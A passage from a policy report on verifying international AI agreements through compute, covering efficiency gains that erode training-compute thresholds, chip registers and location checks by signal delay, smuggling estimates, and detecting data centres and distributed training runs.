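### Is compute necessary?

The UN Scientific Advisory Board bases its case for verifying AI through compute on five premises: compute is necessary for frontier AI, detectable, excludable (suppliers can withhold it), quantifiable and concentrated in few hands. Compute would not be a measure of capability if frontier AI could be built without it.

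The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. This trend does not show that any particular capability takes a fixed amount of compute, and there is a lot of evidence that the amount needed falls quickly.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collects estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. A 2024 estimate found that pre-training compute falls threefold each year, and a 2025 estimate found a sixfold fall. The author's best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Much of the gain probably comes from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms, although people usually call it algorithmic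 progress.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher estimates for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the least training compute used to reach each of a series of benchmark scores fell. The median fall across the scores was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the author expects about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

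The sixtyfold figure is fragile. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the results for individual scores varied enormously, and those in the main table do range from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The critic also suspected that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, but withdrew that point when the author removed them and the average dropped to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Both agreed that the 2024 estimate of threefold was too low for recent years, partly because it left out everything after pre-training.

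MIRI's analysis measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Other researchers study how quickly better algorithms improve the best models. Catch-up is more relevant to a monitor concerned with a specific dangerous capability, because it determines how soon a laboratory could reach that capability with a training run too small to report.

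Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually across the whole field, and that a developer who uses less compute with the algorithms of the day still gets a weaker model. Epoch AI describes research that offers another argument for measuring compute. In small experiments, the network design behind today's language models needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If some improvements save more compute at larger scale, a small secret project would benefit less from them than a large one. The researchers extrapolated this pattern far beyond the sizes they tested, so the evidence is only suggestive.

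These replies support the claim that the largest training runs will tend to produce the strongest models of their year. They are much less useful if the concern is an absolute level of danger, because a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would be just as dangerous after ten better models had appeared.

### Gains after pre-training

Training compute can fail even to rank models by capability, as OpenAI's GPT-5 showed. Each earlier GPT had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, such as coding.

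The explanation is post-training, the further training a model receives after pre-training, when it learns from its main body of text. Newer post-training methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, to teach it to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the newer methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training. This tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

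In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that post-training improvements were worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and thought they were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. The tenfold estimate is consistent with that, but the EU's and California's thresholds also differ by only a factor of ten.

Epoch AI also expected the effect to be temporary. Post-training compute was about 1% of pre-training compute, and by one estimate developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate it would equal pre-training compute after eight months, and any further growth would noticeably increase the total. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but testing the prediction would require a reliable figure for its compute. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek was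 the only company making reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

Some capability gains require no further training. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts, and the user can tell when an answer is right. If the attempts are independent, fifty of them give a 92% chance of at least one success. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so fifty attempts of 10,000 tokens each with a 405-billion-parameter model take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, roughly a hundred-millionth of the compute used to train it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU, US federal and British approaches and finds that none attaches any obligation to compute at the time of use.

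Heavy use of a model costs money and needs chips, which a monitor might notice. Whether it costs enough to matter is disputed. MIRI's analysis cites research in which a language model produced working software exploits for about 24 dollars each, and infers that the cost of running a model will rarely stop a determined attacker. One critic replied that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks now worth paying for. In either case, a training threshold would not measure how much compute is spent running a model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it wrote far longer answers and cost more to run.

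### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. A laboratory with access to a strong model can therefore nearly match it with a far smaller training run.

Defenders of compute thresholds can argue that distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a larger teacher model, generally lets the student approach the teacher's level but not exceed it. Someone has to train the large model first, and a threshold would cover that run. This argument works well when one government regulates both laboratories, but it is weaker across borders, because the teacher may be an American model and the student a project in a country that has signed no agreement. To anticipate the student,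 a monitor would have to treat the teacher's training run as a warning that others may distill the model.

### Detecting and withholding compute

The Board's second premise is that large-scale development needs a lot of physical equipment, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. This is true of companies' current training runs, which they have no reason to hide. Scher and Thiergart expect a government breaking a ban on large runs to act differently, and say it could spread the work over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Efficiency gains also weaken detection, since a run that needs a tenth of the compute needs a tenth of the chips or time.

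The third premise is that suppliers can withhold compute from those who break the rules. The Board acknowledges that chips can be smuggled and that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. A larger problem is that withholding chips from a laboratory only prevents it from training. If someone else has already trained a model and the weights are available, the laboratory needs only enough hardware to run it.

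Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year through open models that run on a personal computer. Anyone who obtains an open model can also train it further without repeating the pre-training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be less than $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, far below any threshold in the table. Stolen weights have the same effect, but without a public announcement.

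A lag of several months could still give governments some time to repair the weaknesses a new model has exposed, provided they learned of the model when it was first trained. Compute also limits what the holder of a copied model can do with it, because running thousands of copies at once takes many chips. That limit does not protect against uses that need only one copy, such as getting advice on building a weapon.

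### Agreeing on what to count

An engineer can count operations, but it is difficult to decide which ones to attribute to a model. DistilBERT's training compute is 3% of BERT's, but it would be 103% if it included the training of BERT, its teacher. Similar questions arise over text that one model generates to train another, and over the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning.

The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its preamble mentions fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it and developers fine-tune so often that remeasuring each time would be a burden. A year later Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to updating the weights of the released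 model, with specific exceptions. The change makes sense now that post-training can be a large part of the total.

Heim and Koessler also pointed out that exact methods hardly matter when the compute used to train leading models grows fourfold every year. That is a fair defence of a filter meant to pick out only the largest models, but it would be less convincing in a treaty dispute over a model at 90% of the limit. The parties would need to agree in advance on what to count, as nuclear safeguards did with significant quantities of plutonium.

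### How concentrated is it?

The Board's last premise is that few companies can afford frontier training, and that one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. If so, monitoring would need cooperation from only a few firms and governments. Chip manufacturing will probably stay concentrated for some time, because new factories are slow and expensive to build. The number of organisations able to train a model of a given capability is less likely to stay small.

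Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, or grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would reduce the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 4.2 each year. A model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $4 million two years later. The largest training runs may still be limited to a handful of companies, but a treaty aimed at a fixed capability would have to monitor a growing number of developers.

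According to Heim and Koessler, AI tools specialised for particular biological tasks take about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and data quality matters much more to what they can do. Heim and Koessler leave open whether a compute threshold makes sense for these tools.

### How a threshold decays

The efficiency estimates show how long a threshold keeps its meaning. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the time for a tenfold fall is

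$$t = \frac{1}{\log_{10} r}$$

The table starts from a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP on the day a treaty is signed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years | Compute needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $4.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
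| 60 times | 0.6 years | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP |

The last figure is implausible, since a single A100 could perform that many operations in about seven minutes. A sixtyfold annual fall might describe a short period of rapid catching up, but it cannot continue for five years. The other two rows are still worrying. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years. If a compute limit were reviewed on the same schedule, then even at the slowest of the three rates, a laboratory could reach the original capability with 1/243 of the compute limit by the first review.

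The EU's experience suggests that even a much easier procedure can be slow. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without rewriting the Act. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the threshold still reflected 2023 technology and that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

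It isn't clear whether the threshold should be lowered or raised. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took $10^{25}$ FLOP in late 2023 would have taken about $6 \times 10^{23}$ by April 2026, so a threshold tied to that capability would have to fall about sixteenfold. Lowering it would bring in many more models when regulators already faced too many. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise a threshold. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or society may get better at coping with them.

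Treaty negotiators could allow for the decay in advance. If they expected a sixfold yearly fall and needed two years to agree on each amendment, they would have to set the initial threshold 36 times lower, at $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP instead of $10^{26}$. That threshold would cover DeepSeek-V3 from the first day and, at Heim and Koessler's prices, any organisation with about 2 million dollars to spend on a training run.

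They could instead write a yearly reduction into the treaty, but they would have to choose a rate. After two years, a threshold that fell sixfold a year would be a quarter of one that fell threefold a year. Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold that moves automatically with the largest known model, for example by staying at a tenth of its training compute. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the threshold would rise as the largest models grew, exempting models that had been considered dangerous enough to cover a few years earlier.

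The most workable arrangement is probably for the treaty itself to require that large training runs be declared and for a technical committee to set the compute threshold, with a scheduled review at least once a year. Governments would have to accept that the committee might extend their obligations without a new ratification. Some would refuse, and a treaty that kept the threshold in its main text would need another way to cover small models.

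### Selecting models for scrutiny

Academics disagree less about the facts than about what a compute threshold is for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects hard-coded thresholds to fail. Heim and Koessler accept much of the uncertainty and would still use compute, but only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would then undergo capability tests, and its safeguards would depend on the results. Erben and colleagues suggest using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since tracking a particular level of capability becomes harder as algorithms improve.

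Training compute is a better criterion for deciding which models to scrutinize than the alternatives available before a model exists. Regulators cannot test a model or count its users before it is trained. Once a model is in use, its number of users is a helpful second criterion, because a moderately capable model that millions of people depend on may deserve more attention than a stronger one that few people use. A false alarm also imposes a relatively small burden, since the developer of a large but harmless model has to run some tests and can then argue for an exemption.

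A monitor learns much less from a model falling below the threshold. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, because it is an advanced model of its kind and the Act's criteria specifically mention biological sequences. Training compute could not settle that question. Someone would have to examine what ESM3 can do, and an inspectorate could not do that for every model below the threshold.

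## Counting and locating chips and data centres

A compute threshold is of little use to monitors who cannot tell which organisations have the hardware to cross it. They could track AI chips from the factory to their owners, or search for the data centres that hold them. How well either method works depends on how many chips a worrying training run needs.

### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

The number of chips follows from the training compute:

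$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{training compute}}{\text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate, or top speed, that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data and for each other. An Nvidia H100 has a peak rate of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 performs about $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, therefore needs about 29,000 H100s, and one of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the EU's threshold, needs about 2,900.

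Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts. That is 1.2 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it, about as much as an average American home uses. At that rate, the larger run would draw about 35 megawatts and the smaller one 3.5.

| Training compute | Length of run | H100s needed | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 100 days | 29,000 | 35 MW |
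| $10^{26}$ FLOP | One year | 7,900 | 9.5 MW |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 100 days | 2,900 | 3.5 MW |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | One year | 790 | 1 MW |

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. At 30% utilisation, the 100-day run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would need 39,000 chips instead of 29,000. Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's peak rate, which could halve the number of chips needed. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer, although its competitors' algorithms will improve in the meantime.

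Chips also become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year, which would reduce the 35 megawatts to 14 after two years. If the compute that algorithms need also fell by two-thirds each year, the same capability would take 1.5 megawatts by then.

The chip counts determine how accurate a monitor's records must be, much as the IAEA's significant quantities do for plutonium. If a country has a million H100s, the monitor must account for about 97% of them to rule out a hidden 100-day run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, and 99.7% to rule out one of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

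### A register from factory to scrapyard

Several companies handle an AI chip before anyone can use it. A firm such as Nvidia designs it, and a foundry, usually TSMC, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the most advanced of these machines. Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. Server makers build the packaged chips into computers, often with eight chips in each, and sell the computers directly or through distributors to cloud companies and other data centre operators.

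Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that fabricate leading AI chips, so a register could record almost every new chip when it is made. Chips are harder to track once they reach server makers and resellers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that those indicted that month included a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro.

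In February 2024 the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* summarised a proposal by nineteen researchers for an international chip register. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, auditors would check the reports regularly, and each chip might carry a unique identifier. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of owners and locations in less than a year.

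The record for each chip would begin when it passed its factory tests and was given an identity. The seller and the buyer would both report every sale, so that a false or missing report would show up as a mismatch. The operator would then report where it had installed the chip and any later move. The last entry would record the chip's destruction, which an independent witness would need to confirm. If nobody checked the remains, an operator could write off working chips as scrap. In a country with a million chips and a 5% annual failure rate, as many as 50,000 chips a year could leave the register this way, more than enough for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

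Sales reports show who bought a chip but not where it is now. A serial number connects the report to a physical chip, but only if the number and the chip stay together. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* (2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers moved serial-number labels onto dummy servers while the real servers went to China. An inspector who read only the labels would have missed the swap. A private key stored inside the chip is better evidence, because the inspector can send the chip a random number to sign and check its signature.

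Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 5% of them are missing, checking 60 serial numbers at random gives a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 45%, and inspectors would need to check about 300 to bring it back to 95%. Accounting for 99.7% of a country's chips would take even larger samples at many sites.

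Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compares ways to make these checks affordable for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Visits are effective but expensive. An auditor can direct a video tour of the site instead, but an operator could stage the tour or generate false video with AI. Avellar suggests starting with remote location checks, then requesting video or sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This would make good use of a small team of inspectors, provided that the remote checks catch most diverted chips.

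### Locating a chip by signal delay

A remote location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted computer with a known position, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. If the round trip takes time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the landmark satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre. Each millisecond of the round trip therefore allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance.

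Suppose a company has permission to use its chips in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from one of them within 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China, about 2,000 kilometres away. Replies to other landmark servers put the chip within a circle around each one, and it must be where all the circles overlap.

A slow reply is harder to interpret. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the circle around Kuala Lumpur would have a radius of 3,000 kilometres and include much of southern China as well as most of Southeast Asia. The chip might be in China, or a busy network or an indirect route might have delayed the signal. An operator cannot make the signal arrive sooner, and adding delay would only enlarge the circle, as a commentary in the Washington Examiner points out. A circle that reached a forbidden country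 would give the monitor a reason to ask questions.

Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* (2025), expected the method to show which country a chip is in. That seems realistic for Malaysia, but less so for a data centre 50 kilometres from a border, where half a millisecond of unexplained delay would make it unclear which side the chip is on. The time a chip takes to sign its reply adds to the uncertainty. The method usually could not distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

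The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could put it in another device near the landmark and have that device respond in place of a chip on the other side of the world. Scher and Thiergart note that H100s contain a private key, but they consider current chips probably insecure against the most capable states and expect secure new chips to take at least two years to develop. Key extraction was still the main weakness when MIRI's *Summary* restated their proposals in March 2026.

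Even a secure chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar therefore warns that the method gives little information about chips while they are in transit or in warehouses, when many diversions would happen. A chip might also fail to reply because it is broken, or because its owner keeps a sensitive network offline. The monitor would need a rule for chips that don't reply, such as visiting any chip that has missed its checks for several weeks. She would still not know who was using the chip or for what.

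### Tools on offer and a bill in Congress

Chip makers have some experience of locating chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (2025) cites two sources who say Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses a similar method to protect its own AI chips from theft. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location verification, says working prototypes exist on H100s.

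In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a US congressman and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

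Nvidia's own tool makes it hard to claim that monitoring chips is never feasible. In December 2025, the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional service for managing data centres. Customers install a program on their servers, and it sends Nvidia information about each chip's condition and configuration. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that the software can use network delays to estimate where chips are. The software cannot switch chips off. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

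A tool for locating chips catches few smugglers if they can decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its tool, Fleet Intelligence, at all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia could then help US auditors check where the chips are, and it plans physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips but that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company has not given a timetable or said exactly how it will verify locations.

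Older chips will remain a weak point. NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence can monitor three generations of its chips but can cryptographically check only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The oldest, Hopper, includes the H100. China would probably not accept a register run by an American company for American auditors, so international monitoring would require an independent body with its own access to the chips' replies and a way to check the software.

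A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (2026), congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but the chip bill was not yet law.

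The bill is more flexible than its supporters suggest when they talk about tracking. The March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or periodic audits at the customer's site. ZDNet Korea noted that it did not force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the Commerce Secretary could waive some rules to protect American competitiveness. The CAIS Action Fund defends the audit option because it suits offline sites.

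Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to "periodic" inspections because an operator who can predict the date can make the site look right that day. Visits should instead be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and regulators could act on it without amending the law. Foster intends to go further and propose that each advanced chip should need a licence to operate.

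### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and public figures differ partly because they measure different things. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and traced $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asian trade routes. That total covers only the shipments it could identify. A US senator's office said that reports had identified at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals of over $100 million, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026). Prosecutors in the March 2026 case alleged dealings worth billions of dollars.

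The table converts these amounts into numbers of chips, assuming that each H100 and its share of a server cost $40,000. Prices vary by chip and seller, and people who buy from smugglers may pay much more.

| Evidence | Value | Approximate number of chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS investigation | $13.4 million | 340 | Shipments that investigators traced |
| Senator's office | Over $800 million | Over 20,000 | Deals by eight reported networks |
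| Charges of March 2026 | At least $2 billion, if "billions" means two or more | At least 50,000 | Prosecutors' allegations in one case |

The rows overlap in time and perhaps in the deals they cover, so they shouldn't be added together. The first row is also far too small to estimate the whole trade. But if the charges are accurate, a single group moved more chips than a 100-day run of $10^{26}$ FLOP requires.

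Sales to intermediaries are another clue, but they are easy to overinterpret. C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive says his company has "counted every one" of the chips it deployed. At $40,000 each, the purchases would cover about 115,000 chips, which would draw roughly 140 megawatts. In April 2026 a Malaysian landlord ended Megaspeed's lease and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 57,000 chips.

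Megaspeed may have used other data centres, and the chips' prices and power needs varied, so the difference doesn't show that any chips are missing. An auditor could still ask where the remaining chips are and what powers them. Comparing sales with electricity requires no access to the customer's software or data, and it can be done for any large buyer listed in a register.

Whistleblowers might reveal what the sales records leave out. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would pay them 10% to 30% of any fines their information leads to. A reward of that size could persuade employees of resellers or shipping companies to report what they know. A government would find it harder to select these employees for loyalty than the staff of a secret state project.

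### Finding large data centres

A monitor can also look for the data centres themselves. AI supercomputers consist of tens of thousands of chips in data centres that are often the size of several football fields, according to the University of Cambridge's summary. Satellite images show when construction starts, how large the halls are and when the electrical substation and cooling equipment arrive.

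Cooling equipment is an especially useful guide to a data centre's power capacity because computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the power capacity of the largest AI data centres, based on satellite images, permits and company announcements. Its researchers identify the cooling units in an image and work out how much heat they could remove. Enough cooling for 100 megawatts of computers, for example, could support about 83,000 H100s. Chips two years newer would do about 2.6 times as much computing with the same power, so a monitor also needs to know which generation of chips the data centre uses.

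Other evidence can confirm or correct the estimate. An agreement with the electricity company gives the maximum supply. A permit for backup generators may list their number and size, which suggests how much load the operator expects. Thermal images can help show whether a finished hall is in use. Much of this evidence depends on public records and companies' cooperation, which a state trying to hide a data centre would not provide. The state could also build more cooling than it used, or supply power from a source that doesn't appear in commercial records.

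The main problem with monitoring sites below the very largest is that AI data centres look similar to many others. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and that more than 80% of data centre electricity in 2024 was used for work other than AI. AI's share has surely grown since, but a monitor who treated every 35-megawatt site as suspicious would still spend much of her time investigating ordinary cloud services.

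### Following chips rather than buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips partly because a rule about data centres would cover too much. Inspectors would enter buildings that hold no AI chips, including those that run governments' classified networks, and would still end up looking for chips. The supply chain also makes new chips easier to track than buildings, which anyone can construct. But their case depends most on distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites.

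In ordinary training, groups of chips process different parts of the data and combine their results after each step. One exchange could involve as much data as a copy of the whole model, which for a 400-billion-weight model would take almost 11 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection. Links inside a data centre are fast enough for this, but a developer training across distant sites needs very fast connections or a method that exchanges results less often. Exchanging them every hundred steps would cut the traffic a hundredfold, though the model may learn less efficiently.

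By 2024, Google had trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, using its own fast network and combining results at every training step. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, researchers had tested combining results less often mostly on small models, but the two expected that a determined state could make this work at large scale. In their example, a state divides 100,000 H100s among 20 sites at 30% extra cost, which they consider well within its budget.

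The same penalty would raise the number of H100s needed for the run of $10^{26}$ FLOP from 29,000 to about 37,600. Eight sites could each hold 4,700 of them and draw 5.6 megawatts, about as much as 5,000 American homes. None of the eight would appear on a list of data centres above 10 megawatts. A monitor who relied on satellite images would have to examine far more buildings, and each could have far more innocent explanations.

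Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the number of chips that must be missing from a chip register, and the inefficiency of distributed training increases it. Distributed training is therefore a strong argument for Scher and Thiergart's approach. They accept that looking for data centres may be effective if the only sites that matter are those with more than 50,000 chips, which would draw about 60 megawatts. It may also be enough for monitoring commercial developers that are not trying to hide.

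Comparing a realistic search for buildings with a nearly complete register weakens their argument. If a country has five million H100s and the register covers 95% of them, 250,000 are unaccounted for, enough for eight simultaneous runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP. A monitor could not rule out a hidden run, however well she tracked the registered chips. She would still want satellite images and electricity records to look for the buildings where unregistered chips are running.

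### Chips that a register would miss

The largest gap at first would be the chips sold before the register existed. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that there were already millions of them and that nobody had tracked them centrally. Manufacturers' sales records would identify the first buyers, and governments could require current owners to declare what they have. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might find some of the rest.

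Scher and Thiergart also suggest fitting existing chips with a small secure processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, so that the chips could report their location. They expect this to take one to two years to develop and another to produce and install. It would work only on chips that inspectors could already reach, so it would help them keep track of declared chips but not find undeclared ones.

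Waiting for old chips to wear out is not a good solution either. Unregistered chips will become a smaller share of the total as companies buy new ones, but whether someone could use them to reach a given dangerous capability depends on how many there are. A hundred thousand unregistered H100s could perform three 100-day training runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP at once. If algorithms needed a third as much compute each year as the year before, then after two years the same chips could do work that would take 900,000 today, or less if some had failed.

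A register must also define an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in US export controls, which include performance and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. An early draft of the Chip Security Act excluded consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. This exclusion spares millions of people who play computer games, but some consumer chips are useful for AI. The restricted chips that C4ADS traced included Nvidia's AD102 series, which Nvidia uses in both gaming and professional cards. Pooling enough gaming cards for a very large run would be awkward, and Scher and Thiergart expect spies or whistleblowers to notice it.

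China's domestic chip production is a more lasting problem. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring factories and lithography machines could prevent secret chip production for years, but China makes AI chips openly. Huawei designs them and the foundry SMIC makes them, and neither would report to a register based on American companies' sales. If China joined an agreement, its factories could report the same way as TSMC. If it did not, a monitor would have to estimate their output from the machines they own, the share of chips that work and the products on sale.

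Chipmaking machines can also be moved between factories. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports lawmakers' concern that Chinese firms could buy equipment for older factories and later use it in more advanced ones. The Match Act, which congressional leaders have also attached to the defence bill, would apply sales restrictions to whole companies instead of particular plants. For the same reason, a monitor would need to track the important machines individually. However, Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that tighter export controls might speed up China's own chip production, which would increase the number of chips outside the register.

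Finally, a developer can use chips without owning them. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. A register could list all of those chips correctly, and a location check could confirm that each was in Malaysia, while the model they trained belonged to a laboratory in another country. The model's weights could then be sent across the border in minutes. To connect the chips to a developer, a monitor needs the cloud company's customer records. A US rule of November 2026 begins to address this need by requiring some overseas data centres to identify their users.

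## Checking what declared computing power is used for

A monitor who has counted the chips in a declared data centre still does not know what they are computing. She could ask the operator for a record of everything the chips did and check part of it, or measure the machines from outside and look for readings that contradict the record. Researchers have worked out both approaches in some detail, but neither is yet reliable enough to use between rival states.

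According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the monitor of a declared data centre has to establish that the declared work took place, that it complied with the rules, and that the same chips did no other large job. A violator would exploit the weakest check, so the monitor's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it.

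### Notice, logs and saved states

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every training run of more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A company has 10,000 H100s in a data centre that inspectors have visited, and it plans to train a model with 250 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the run needs $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so the company has to declare it.

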